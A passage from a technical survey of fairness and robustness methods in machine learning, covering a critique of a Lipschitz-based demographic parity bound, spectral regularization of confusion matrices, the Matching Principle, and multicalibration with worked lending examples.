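Even a tight version of the bound would limit a different quantity from the one that defines demographic parity. Zhang and colleagues define parity by predicted labels, but they bound the difference between the groups' mean sigmoid outputs and treat it as equal to the difference in predicted labels. The two are equal if the lender makes each decision at random, giving an applicant who scores 0.7 a 70% chance of approval. Lenders normally apply a threshold instead, and the two can then differ.

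Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.51 and everyone in the other scores 0.49. The mean scores differ by only 0.02, but with a threshold of 0.5 the lender approves the whole first group and nobody in the second, which is the largest parity gap possible. If everyone in the first group instead scores 0.95 and everyone in the second scores 0.55, the means differ by 0.4 and the lender approves everyone. A limit on $L$ doesn't prevent the first case. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 correspond to logits of about 0.04 and $-0.04$, and a network with $L=3$ can produce that difference between applicants who are only 0.027 apart. The threshold has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small difference in score can change the decision.

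Rescaling makes the problem worse. FairZK's networks have no constant terms, so dividing the last weight matrix by 1,000 doesn't change the sign of any logit, or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. But it divides both terms of the bound by 1,000. For the least fair Adult network, the bound would drop from 98.37 to about 0.098 while the parity gap remained at 0.138. The new bound would be true of the mean scores, which would all lie close to 0.5. A company could get a good fairness score this way without treating any applicant differently. To rule this out, a guarantee about decisions would have to include the number of people in each group who score near the threshold, which $L$ alone doesn't determine.

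## The case for methods built on confusion matrices and perturbation matrices

A bound on a network's weights limits how far its scores can move, but does not limit which decisions follow from those scores. Some researchers have therefore applied the spectral norm to the confusion matrix, which records the decisions. A related proposal uses a perturbation matrix, which describes how inputs are likely to change once a model is in use, and penalizes the model's sensitivity to those changes.

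### A matrix of mistakes

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. In the matrix below, for a hypothetical classifier of dogs, deer and cats, the columns are the true classes and the rows are the predicted classes, both in that order. The diagonal, where correct predictions would go, contains zeros.

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.05&0.30\\0.05&0&0.10\\0.05&0.05&0\end{pmatrix}$$

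The third column shows that the classifier mistakes 30% of cats for dogs and 10% for deer. Each column adds up to the error rate for its class, so the error rates are 10%, 10% and 40%. If the three animals are equally common, overall accuracy is 80%, but accuracy on cats is only 60%. Class fairness requires similar column sums, and researchers usually try to achieve it by reducing the largest one.

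The spectral norm $\|C\|$ limits that largest sum. Multiplying $C$ by a vector with 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere gives column $j$. The vector has length 1, so the column's length is at most $\|C\|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the $K$ entries of a column add up to at most $\sqrt K$ times its length. Together these give

$$\max_j \sum_i C_{ij}\;\le\;\sqrt K\,\|C\| .$$

In the example, the spectral norm is about 0.32 and the bound is about 0.55, compared with a true worst error of 0.40. Since one entry in every column is zero, $\sqrt{K-1}$ can replace $\sqrt{K}$, which lowers the bound to 0.45.

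But a lower norm doesn't always mean higher accuracy on the worst class. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gets 20% of each class wrong and spreads the errors evenly over the other nine labels. Its spectral norm is 0.20. Another classifier makes no errors on nine classes but gets 40% of the tenth wrong, also spread evenly. Its norm is only 0.13, although its worst class has twice the error rate and its accuracy is far less equal across classes. So experiments are needed to show whether penalizing the norm makes accuracy more equal across classes in practice.

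### Worst-class error under attack

Networks trained to resist attacks often protect some classes much better than others. The usual remedy gives more training weight to the classes that do worst on the training images. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, found that the worst class on the training images may not be the worst on the test images, and that reweighting can widen this mismatch. They instead penalize the spectral norm of the confusion matrix under attack. They note that their "robust fairness", which concerns label classes, may differ from traditional definitions of fairness.

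Their justification is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a type of result that limits a classifier's error on new data with a stated probability. The analysis adds random noise to the trained weights. If the predictions survive the noise, the exact values of the weights can't matter much, and the network is less likely to have merely memorized its training images. Jin and colleagues start from a 2012 theorem about the confusion matrices of such randomized classifiers, extend it to ordinary networks and then to attacked inputs, and finally convert the spectral norm into the worst-class error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

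$$\text{worst-class error}\;\le\;\nu\,\|\hat C_\gamma\| + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\nu^2K}{(m-8K)\,\gamma^2}\Bigl[\Phi+\ln\frac{nm}{\delta}\Bigr]}\right).$$

Here $\hat C_\gamma$ is the confusion matrix on attacked training images, which also counts a correct prediction as a mistake if its margin is below $\gamma$. The smallest class has $m$ training images, the network has $n$ layers, and $\nu$ is at most $\sqrt K$. The complexity term $\Phi$ is

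$$\Phi=(B+\varepsilon)^2n^2h\ln(nh)\prod_l\|W_l\|^2\sum_l\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|^2},$$

where $B$ is the largest length of an input, $\varepsilon$ the attack radius, $h$ the number of units per layer, and $\|W_l\|_F$ the square root of the sum of a weight matrix's squared entries. The weights' spectral norms thus return as a measure of complexity.

The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything about a realistic network. A very small network might have five layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1 and inputs no longer than 1, and be trained on ten classes with 5,000 images each. With $\gamma$, $\nu$ and the unspecified constant all set to 1, the second term alone is at least 12.6 for this network, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 78 million images per class. The formula also requires $m>8K$, a condition CIFAR-100 doesn't meet because it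 has 100 classes and only 500 training images in each. It requires $\gamma>0$ as well, but half of the main experiments use $\gamma=0$.

Jin and colleagues also argue that $\nu$ is close to 1 in practice. In a million random ten-class matrices, the ratio of worst-class error to spectral norm averaged 1.06 and never exceeded 1.16. But errors in random matrices are spread fairly evenly, whereas real classifiers tend to confuse particular pairs of classes. In the animal example the ratio is 1.25, even with only three classes.

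The bound is mainly useful for choosing what to penalize. Training needs a gradient, and the confusion matrix doesn't provide one, because a tiny change in the weights usually alters no prediction. Jin and colleagues therefore split the gradient into factors. The effect of each matrix entry on the spectral norm takes little computation. To approximate the effect of the weights on each entry, they use a smooth substitute, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities and the correct label. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They assume that the divergence and the number of mistakes fall together, much as ordinary training reduces cross-entropy to raise accuracy. They multiply the resulting penalty by 0.3 and add it to the usual adversarial training loss.

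In the animal example, the norm changes by 0.94 per unit change in the share of cats mistaken for dogs, by 0.31 for cats mistaken for deer and by 0.15 for deer mistaken for dogs. For the other three errors, it changes by 0.02 or less. Unlike reweighting, which acts on whole classes, the penalty therefore acts on particular confusions. Its effect is almost 30 times stronger on deer mistaken for dogs than on deer mistaken for cats, although both errors happen 5% of the time, because most misclassified cats are also labelled "dog".

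The main test fine-tuned two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. One was trained with TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training, and the other with TRADES-AWP, which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. FRL and FAAL are earlier methods for improving accuracy on the class with the lowest accuracy. The figures are the percentages of images classified correctly under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

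| Fine-tuning | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst class | TRADES-AWP, average | TRADES-AWP, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.51 | 23.20 | 56.18 | 25.80 |
| FRL (0.05 setting) | 49.97 | 35.40 | 46.50 | 27.70 |
| FAAL (AWP version) | 52.45 | 35.40 | 53.93 | 37.00 |
| Spectral penalty, $\gamma=0$ | 53.46 | 36.30 | 54.65 | 37.00 |
| Spectral penalty, $\gamma=0.1$ | 53.38 | 35.60 | 54.49 | 37.60 |

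The penalty raises worst-class accuracy by about 12 or 13 points over no fine-tuning, but FAAL achieves nearly all of that gain. The penalty beats FAAL by at most 0.9 points on the worst class, or nine of its 1,000 test images, and by about one point in average accuracy. Both methods needed two passes through the data, while FRL needed 80. For a larger network that had already trained on a million generated images, the penalty raised worst-class accuracy from 35.1% to 39.3% and lowered average accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, worst-class accuracy rose from 0% to 4%, or two images out of 50. All these accuracies were measured under particular attacks and are not certified guarantees of robustness.

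### Extensions to smoothed classifiers, language models and rare classes

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an input, does provide certificates. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning label gets at least a share $p_a$ of the votes and no other label gets more than $p_b$, the certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Psi^{-1}(p_a)-\Psi^{-1}(p_b)\bigr),$$

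where $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_a=0.9$ and $p_b=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, bound the worst-class error of such a classifier by a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of its confusion matrix, plus a complexity term like the one above. They report that penalizing this eigenvalue significantly improves the worst class's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Their theorem concerns errors on unattacked inputs, however, and doesn't limit how certified radii differ between classes.

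The change from spectral norm to eigenvalue also creates a problem. In the animal example the largest eigenvalue is about 0.17, and $\sqrt3$ times that is 0.29, less than the true worst error of 0.40. If a classifier mistakes 40% of cats for dogs and makes no other errors, its largest eigenvalue is zero. The theorem's multiplier depends only on the number of classes, so the bound is zero whatever the multiplier, even though the classifier gets 40% of cats wrong. The theorem makes sense if "eigenvalue" means the largest singular value, which is what the preceding lemmas bound.

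An ordinary confusion matrix counts only wrong answers as errors. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counts answers that are correct but close to changing. Each entry of its matrix is the average probability that the model gives to a wrong option when a particular option is correct. A smooth gate multiplies this probability by a number close to 1 if the margin is well below a buffer $\gamma$, and close to 0 if it is well above. The paper sets $\gamma$ at the 25th percentile of the margins on held-out perturbed data and calls the buffer "calibrated", but this is unrelated to calibrated confidence.

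Li and colleagues tested their penalty on three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions with typing errors, irrelevant additions or altered formatting. The classes were answer positions, so class fairness here means that a model is as accurate when the correct answer is A as when it is D. The penalty reduced the spectral norm of the matrix in all 18 paired comparisons. Worst-class accuracy rose in 16, in the best case from 26.7% to 36.1% and in four cases by less than one point. The penalty also lowered the spectral norm for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but it did little for worst-class accuracy under attack, which stayed at 0% on a texture dataset, reached at most 0.33% on a pet dataset and remained near 5% on a dataset of everyday objects.

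Unlike the earlier bounds, FragileFlow's theorem has explicit constants:

$$\text{vulnerable risk}\;\le\;\sqrt K\,\|\hat M\|+2\sqrt{\frac{2K\,(\text{KL}+2K\ln 9+\ln\frac2\delta)}{m}} .$$

The vulnerable risk is the largest column sum of the gated matrix on new data, $\hat M$ is the matrix on the sample, and KL measures how far training has moved the randomized weights from their starting distribution. With five options, 2,000 examples of each and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is at least 0.72 even if training changes nothing. Converting this risk into an error rate for the model people use multiplies it by at least 4, and requires that small random changes to the model's weights rarely move the logits much. The lowest norm in the language-model tests with five options was 0.186, which gives $4\times\sqrt5\times0.186\approx1.7$ before any allowance for sampling. An error rate cannot exceed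 1, so the bound guarantees nothing even in this best case.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition*, apply the idea to datasets in which some classes are rare. They multiply each column of the confusion matrix by $(q_j+r_0)^{-1/2}$, where $q_j$ is the class's share of the training data and $r_0$ is a constant, so that errors on rare classes weigh more. Because a batch of 128 images contains few or none from most classes, they keep a moving average of the matrix across batches. On ImageNet-LT, an unbalanced version of ImageNet, worst-class accuracy rose to 18%, compared with 10% for the best earlier methods. On the similar CIFAR100-LT, it rose from 8% to 14%. On ImageNet-LT, the method was more accurate than the most accurate earlier method on the rarest classes (35.8% compared with 32.7%) but less accurate on the most common ones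 (67.0% compared with 70.8%). These experiments measure class fairness on unaltered images, without an attacker.

The theory fits this setting poorly because the bound again requires more than $8K$ training images in every class. For CIFAR100-LT that means more than 800, but the rarest classes have fewer than 20. The weights also differ less than you would expect from the method's description. With the best-performing value, $r_0=0.2$, a class with 5% of the data has a weight of 2.0 and a class with 0.05% has a weight of 2.2. Removing the weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR100-LT from 51.85% to 49.62%, but it also halved the strength of the whole penalty, so the comparison doesn't show that favouring rare classes caused the difference.

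### Calibration and demographic groups

None of these methods bounds calibration. A confusion matrix contains only labels, and temperature scaling changes a model's confidences without changing its predicted labels, so the same matrix is compatible with good or bad calibration. FragileFlow's matrix depends on probabilities, but its bound limits only how much probability goes to wrong answers. Calibration requires confidence to match accuracy, and a penalty that keeps lowering the probability of wrong answers could make a model overconfident.

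The methods also don't measure differences between groups of people. Suppose a lender's classifier processes 1,000 applicants who would repay and 1,000 who would default, with each class split equally between groups $a$ and $b$. It misclassifies 100 people in each class, all from group $b$. Both off-diagonal entries of the confusion matrix are 0.10, so class fairness is perfect. But the true positive rate is 100% in group $a$ and 80% in group $b$, and the false positive rates are 0% and 20%, which violates equalized odds.

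A bound on class error does indirectly limit each group's error rate within the class, which can't exceed the class's error rate divided by the group's share of the class. Here the limit is $0.10/0.5=0.20$, which group $b$ reaches. In the CIFAR-10 results, the worst-class error under attack was above 60%. At that rate, the limit would exceed 1, and so have no effect, for any group that made up less than 60% of the class.

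A more direct approach would give the matrix a separate column for every combination of true label and group. Each column would add up to one group's error rate within one class. The gap between two groups' true positive rates can't exceed the larger of their error rates, so the same spectral norm argument would bound violations of equalized odds. None of these methods takes this approach, which would require enough data on the smallest combination of label and group. The bound would also be informative only if errors were rare in every group.

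### The Matching Principle

Confusion matrices describe the mistakes that result from a change in the input. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, starts instead from the changes themselves, and specifically from those that leave the correct label alone. A different stain on a pathology slide, for example, shouldn't alter the diagnosis. If $\Delta$ is such a change, then

$$\Sigma_{\text{task}}=\mathbb E[\Delta\Delta^\top]$$

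is the second-moment matrix of the shifts. For any direction $u$ of length 1, $u^\top\Sigma_{\text{task}}u$ is the average squared shift in that direction.

Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\text{Tr}\bigl(J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Sigma'\bigr)\bigr].$$

The Jacobian $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the network's internal representation with respect to its input. The matrix $\Sigma'$ specifies which directions the penalty covers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. When $\Sigma'=\Sigma_{\text{task}}$ and the shifts are small, the trace approximates the average squared movement of the representation, which Rajput calls drift.

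The central theorem concerns a linear model. If training on the task alone would produce the weight vector $v$, the penalty changes it to

$$w=(I+2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v ,$$

and the drift is $w^\top\Sigma_{\text{task}}w$. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink to zero in every direction that $\Sigma'$ covers and stay the same in every direction that it misses. The drift can therefore be driven to zero for every relevant $v$ only if $\Sigma'$ covers all the directions in which inputs really shift. Any direction it misses can leave a permanent floor of sensitivity that no increase in $\lambda$ removes.

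Suppose $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and all shifts are horizontal, with an average squared length of 1. The penalties below have the same total size, and $\lambda=5$.

| Penalty | Resulting weights | Drift | Drift as $\lambda\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 | – |
| Horizontal only (matched) | (0.05, 0.80) | 0.003 | 0 |
| Equal in both directions | (0.10, 0.13) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Vertical only (wrong direction) | (0.60, 0.07) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

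When the directions of the shifts are unknown, Rajput recommends the equal penalty, which covers every direction. For small noise, it amounts to the long-established practice of adding random noise to the inputs during training. But the table shows that it also shrinks the useful vertical weight from 0.80 to 0.13, and with unlimited strength it produces a constant predictor. Rajput acknowledges that too large a $\lambda$ can reduce accuracy.

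The current text of Rajput's paper lists what several familiar methods effectively penalize, but Rajput calls the list a diagnostic map rather than a proof, and states that the theorem doesn't equate adversarial training or augmentation with the matched penalty. An online headline for the original version, from May 2026, went much further, describing adversarial training, data augmentation and other methods as estimators of one matrix. The coverage theorem holds for linear models, and the equal-penalty result extends in a limited way to networks whose Jacobian barely varies between inputs. Rajput lists as an open problem whether the coverage theorem holds for deep networks in general.

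The paper's own experiments are also evidence against treating the methods as interchangeable. In one, Rajput built $\Sigma'$ from the perturbations of an adversarial attack on CIFAR-10 and compared the resulting penalty with adversarial training. The penalty gave higher accuracy on clean images (81.0% against 64.7%) and on images with random noise (73.8% against 62.2%). Under the attack, its accuracy was only 16.6%, against 44.6% for adversarial training, so penalizing the attack's second moments did not reproduce the effect of training on it.

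Some form of penalty improved on unpenalized training in all 15 main comparisons, which spanned seven domains, though the form varied between comparisons. The evidence that choosing the right directions matters is weaker. On small images of clothing with noise in 16 known directions, Rajput first removed the chosen directions completely. Accuracy was 75.8% with the correct directions, 65.5% with all directions treated equally, 44.1% with the wrong directions and 39.9% with no intervention. With the trainable penalty, the figures were 64.6%, 61.6%, 61.8% and 44.0%, so penalizing the wrong directions worked about as well as penalizing all of them. The permanent floor result applies to unlimited $\lambda$, and practical penalties may be too weak to show the floor.

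Even where the theorem applies, it limits only an average over shifts and provides no certified radius. An average squared change of 0.01 in a score could mean a change of 1 in 1% of cases and none in the rest, and an attacker would look for that 1%. The penalty doesn't determine calibration either. Rajput notes that halving the internal representation and doubling the final layer's response to it divides the penalty by four but leaves every prediction and confidence the same.

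The theory covers only shifts that preserve the label, so differences between demographic groups mostly fall outside it. If the groups have different base rates, their members can't be paired so that both people in every pair have the same label. One could still add to $\Sigma'$ the direction from one group's average applicant to the other's, and in a linear model a strong penalty would then pull the groups' mean logits together.

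## The case for requiring calibration on many subpopulations at once

Advocates of multicalibration want a model's scores to match repayment rates in thousands of overlapping subpopulations at once. Among self-employed women under 30 who score 0.6, for example, 60% should repay. None of the matrix methods shows whether this is true even of everyone who scores 0.6. Researchers introduced multicalibration for fairness, and later work showed that it also helps when the population changes or when someone has corrupted the training data.

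### From two groups to half a million

A lender's scores can be calibrated for a group as a whole and still ignore differences between its members. Suppose half the members are certain to repay, the other half are certain to default, and the lender can tell them apart from their application forms. Giving everyone in the group a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but it could lead the lender to deny loans to the half who would repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses an example like this to argue that calibration should also hold within the subpopulations of a protected group.

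Calibration can't hold in every subset. One subset contains exactly the people who will default, and calibrating a score on it would require knowing the future. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only subpopulations that a simple computation can pick out from the data, for instance by checking four attributes. If the form has 30 yes-or-no attributes, there are 438,480 combinations of four attributes and their values. An auditor who looks back at the outcomes will always find some people who did better than their scores, and the restriction separates those the lender could have identified beforehand from those who were merely lucky.

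Let $p^*(x)$ be the probability that an applicant with features $x$ repays, given everything the lender knows. A score $f$ is multicalibrated on a collection $\mathcal C$ of subpopulations, to within a tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)-p^*(X)\,\big|\,X\in C,\;f(X)=v\bigr]\Bigr|\le\alpha$$

for every $C$ in $\mathcal C$ and every score $v$. The definition exempts a share $\alpha$ of each subpopulation, because nobody can reliably check an average over a handful of people. The true probabilities $p^*$ pass this test for any collection. So multicalibration, unlike demographic parity, never rules out the most accurate score.

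### Correcting one biased average at a time

The basic algorithm is short:

1. Start from any score, such as 0.5 for everyone or the output of an existing model.
2. Sort the scores into narrow bands. For each subpopulation and band with enough people in it, compare the average score with the share who repaid.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that subpopulation and band, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
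4. Repeat until no such difference remains, then give everyone in a band the band's average score.

The hypothetical lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in group $a$ and 30 in group $b$ would repay. The lender first gives everyone a score of 0.45. Group $a$ has 40 self-employed members, of whom 18 would repay, and group $b$ has 20, of whom 6 would repay. The collection consists of group $a$, group $b$ and the self-employed.

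| Step | People corrected | Number | Old score | Share who repay | New score | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | 0.45 | 49.50 |
| 1 | Group $a$ at 0.45 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 47.25 |
| 2 | Group $b$ at 0.45 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 45.00 |
| 3 | Self-employed at 0.60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 44.10 |
| 4 | Group $a$ at 0.60 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 43.50 |

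Step 3 disturbs the correction made in step 1. Once the self-employed have moved to 0.45, the 60 members of group $a$ who still score 0.60 have a repayment rate of 70%, so the lender has to correct their scores again. It isn't obvious that such corrections will ever stop undoing one another.

The squared error shows that they can't. Suppose a correction adds $\delta$ to the scores of $n$ people. Because $\delta$ is the average of $y_i-f_i$ over those people, where $y_i$ is 1 for someone who repays and 0 otherwise, the squared error falls by

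$$\sum_i (y_i-f_i)^2-\sum_i (y_i-f_i-\delta)^2 \;=\; 2\delta\sum_i(y_i-f_i)-n\delta^2 \;=\; n\delta^2 .$$

In step 3, for example, it falls by $40\times0.15^2=0.9$. If the algorithm starts with 0.5 for everyone, the total for $N$ people is $N/4$, and it cannot drop below zero. If every correction is at least 0.05 and applies to at least 1% of the population, each one reduces the total by at least $0.000025N$, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections. This limit does not depend on the number of subpopulations in the collection.

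Since every correction lowers the squared error, calibration and accuracy improve together, at least when the averages are exact. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that one can make any model multicalibrated while increasing its mean squared distance from the true probabilities by less than $6\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.05$, this bound is 0.3, but a constant score of 0.5 has a mean squared distance of at most 0.25. The theorem is therefore informative only when the tolerance $\alpha$ is below about 0.04.

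In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) study a general version of the algorithm and find that improving calibration can increase overall error when data is limited, because late corrections may fit noise in the sample. Their version uses one part of the data to propose corrections and another to choose the correction for the largest remaining bias, and it stops when that bias is small enough. They prove that a model is multicalibrated when this rule stops the process.

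Their simulation also illustrates why an accurate model may need correcting. It compares a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a linear model on artificial data in which gender and ethnicity affect the outcome. Over 50 repetitions, the forest often had lower overall error but larger bias within groups. A linear model fitted by least squares has zero average error in each group on its training data if group membership is among its inputs. When Ye and Li removed the group variables, the linear model's group biases grew.

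### The cost in computation and data

Finding a subpopulation with a biased score is the step that takes the most computation. Checking subpopulations one by one is feasible for half a million combinations of attributes, but not for every group that a small decision tree can define. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the search is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever a good rule exists in a given class. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows as some power of the number of subpopulations. Practical versions use ordinary regressions or decision trees to find patterns in the remaining errors, and may miss a biased subpopulation.

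The algorithm also needs more data than a one-off check of the same groups would. It chooses which people to examine next based on its earlier scores, so if it reuses the same records, it may start adjusting its scores to fit chance patterns in those records. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues handled this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any single record can influence the result.

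*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) puts the number of examples that multicalibration needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ at about $\varepsilon^{-3}$, compared with about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for ordinary calibration. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means 8,000 examples instead of 400. But the algorithms that achieved this rate produced randomized scores, so two applicants with identical forms could receive different scores by chance. The best known method for fixed scores needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ examples, or 64 million for the same error.

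*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example of why a lender can't simply draw random scores once and keep them. Suppose half of all applicants submit one form and always default, and the other half submit another form and always repay. The lender gives each defaulter a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise, and reverses these probabilities for those who repay. The scores are perfectly calibrated, because a third of the people who score 1/3 repay, as do two thirds of those who score 2/3. If the lender instead permanently assigns one of these two scores to each form, any assignment has a calibration error of at least 1/6.

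The difficulty arises only with forms that many people share, and for these the lender has data. Noarov and Roth use the training examples to compute a confidence interval for the repayment rate of each form. The interval is narrow for common forms and covers everything from 0 to 1 for rare ones. They then learn a randomized score that stays close to these intervals and fix its coin tosses. Where the interval is narrow, the toss makes little difference, and where it is wide, so few people share the form that the errors average out. The resulting fixed scores need only about

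$$\frac{1/\varepsilon+\log|\mathcal C|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, again without constants and logarithmic factors. For the 438,480 combinations of attributes and $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is about 13,000.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups, though, because $\varepsilon$ here limits a group's error multiplied by its share of the population. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, $\varepsilon=0.05$ therefore permits any error at all. Bringing the average error inside that group down to 0.05 would require $\varepsilon=0.0025$, which makes $\varepsilon^{-3}$ 64 million again. Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. It requires calibration in the population as a whole, but only a correct average score in each subpopulation. According to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026), it needs fewer examples than multicalibration, but under this weaker requirement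 a fixed score does need more examples than a randomized one.

### Why the scores stay correct in a new population

A subpopulation can also be a set of weights. If $h(x)$ is the weight of a person with features $x$, exact multicalibration requires

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-f(X))\,h(X)\,\big|\,f(X)\bigr]=0\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in the collection.}$$

An ordinary subpopulation gives its members a weight of 1 and everyone else 0.

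Now suppose the mix of applicants changes, but an applicant with given features is exactly as likely to repay as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, meaning how common the features $x$ are in the new population divided by how common they were in the old one. Averaging over the new population is the same as averaging over the old one with weights $w$, so

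$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}\bigl[Y-f(X)\,\big|\,f(X)=v\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X)\,(Y-f(X))\,\big|\,f(X)=v\bigr]}{\mathbb E_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X)\,\big|\,f(X)=v\bigr]} .$$

If $w$ belongs to the collection, the numerator is zero and the score is calibrated in the new population too. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2022 and called the property universal adaptability. The lender can use the same score for every population whose likelihood ratio is in the collection, without knowing in advance which population comes next, retraining the score, or collecting data from the new population.

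In the lender's example, group $a$ had 40 self-employed members and 60 employees. Suppose next year's applicants from that group are 60 self-employed people and 40 employees, with the same repayment rates of 45% and 70%. Then 55 of the 100 will repay, so the score of 0.60 that step 2 gave the whole group is 5 percentage points too high. The scores after step 4 are still correct because the shift only changes how many people receive each score, whereas a Lipschitz bound would not guarantee that scores stay correct under this shift.

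Remaining calibrated doesn't make a score informative, however. A stronger theorem by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, covers accuracy. They assume that the collection is rich enough to contain a useful predictor wherever one exists, and that multiplying a function in it by a likelihood ratio gives another function in it. The score's mean squared error in any of the new populations is then within $3\gamma$ of the lowest possible, provided that its squared calibration error in the old population is at most

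$$\frac{\gamma^6}{256\,m^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of distinct scores. With ten scores and $\gamma=0.05$, the limit is about $6\times10^{-13}$. Verifying so small an error would take more than a trillion examples, so the theorem explains why the method can work but certifies nothing for a dataset of realistic size.

In practice, robustness depends on whether the collection contains the likelihood ratio of the shift that actually happens. Ye and Li prove that the final model, which accumulates the algorithm's corrections, is multicalibrated on everything that combinations of those corrections can approximate. This class may be much larger than the one the algorithm searched. They also extend the guarantee to shifts whose likelihood ratio is only near this class. However, nobody can check in advance whether a future shift's likelihood ratio will be in or near it.

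### When the relationship to the outcome changes too

Covariate shift excludes many important cases. In a recession, applicants with the same forms as before default more often, and no reweighting by features can represent that. Wu and colleagues therefore let the weights $h(x,y)$ depend on the outcome as well. If the collection contains the likelihood ratio of features and outcomes together for each possible new population, they prove that

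$$\text{error of } f\;\le\;\text{lowest error of } g(f) \text{ over all functions } g\;+\;2\sqrt{\alpha}$$

in every one of them, where $\alpha$ is now the squared calibration error. So no fixed rule for converting the scores into other scores, such as "subtract 0.1 from everything above 0.7", could improve them much in any of these populations. They also show that this is essentially equivalent to invariance, a goal from research on causal prediction, which requires that the same score mean the same thing in every environment.

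One of their examples shows what this costs. Suppose $Y$ is the severity of an illness, $X_1$ is one of its causes and $X_2$ is a symptom:

$$Y=X_1+\epsilon_1,\qquad X_2=Y+\epsilon_2 ,$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are independent noise. If both have a variance of 1, the best prediction is the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Predicting from the cause alone doubles the error to 1. But if the symptom becomes less reliable in a new population and the variance of $\epsilon_2$ rises to 9, the error of the average rises to 2.5, while the error of the cause alone stays at 1. Wu and colleagues show that the cause alone satisfies their extended condition for a suitable weight, $h=Y-X_2$, and that the most accurate predictor does not.

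The extension therefore loses the agreement with accuracy that made multicalibration attractive. It can also be impossible to satisfy. If the collection contains both the constant 1 and the outcome $Y$, a multicalibrated score would have to predict every outcome exactly. Choosing the weights then means judging which changes to prepare for.

To find such scores, Wu and colleagues developed MC-Pseudolabel, which corrects an existing model through a series of ordinary regressions. They prove that it converges when the data are Gaussian. In their experiments, it outperformed existing methods at predicting poverty, personal income and power consumption on real data in which the relationship between features and outcome changes. It also adds no settings to tune, which is useful because a developer usually has no data from the future population to tune them on.

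### Keeping one group's bad data from harming another

Training data can also be wrong in ways that affect some people more than others. Survey respondents from one region may give unreliable answers, or someone may falsify records. With ordinary training, these errors can also worsen predictions for people whose own records are accurate. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) gives the example of a learner that must predict the same label for everyone and uses the more common label in the training data. If 501 of 1,001 past borrowers repaid, it predicts that everyone will repay, and changing one of those repayments to a default reverses the prediction for everyone.

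Hu, Peale and Shen define a learning algorithm as multigroup robust if corrupted data can change a group's average prediction only in proportion to the corruption within that group. Let $p$ be the model trained on $n$ clean records and $p'$ the model trained on the corrupted ones. With high probability, every group $C$ in the collection must satisfy

$$\bigl|\mathbb E[(p(X)-p'(X))\,\mathbf 1_C(X)]\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{\bigl|\text{change in the number of positive labels in } C\bigr|+\text{records added to or removed from } C}{n}+\varepsilon ,$$

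where $\mathbf 1_C$ is 1 for members of $C$ and 0 for others. Suppose a group accounts for 1,000 of 10,000 records, and someone changes 50 of its members from "defaulted" to "repaid". The left side may then be at most $0.005+\varepsilon$. Since the group makes up a tenth of the population, its average score may change by 5 points plus $10\varepsilon$. If someone changes 2,000 records outside the group and none inside it, only the $10\varepsilon$ remains.

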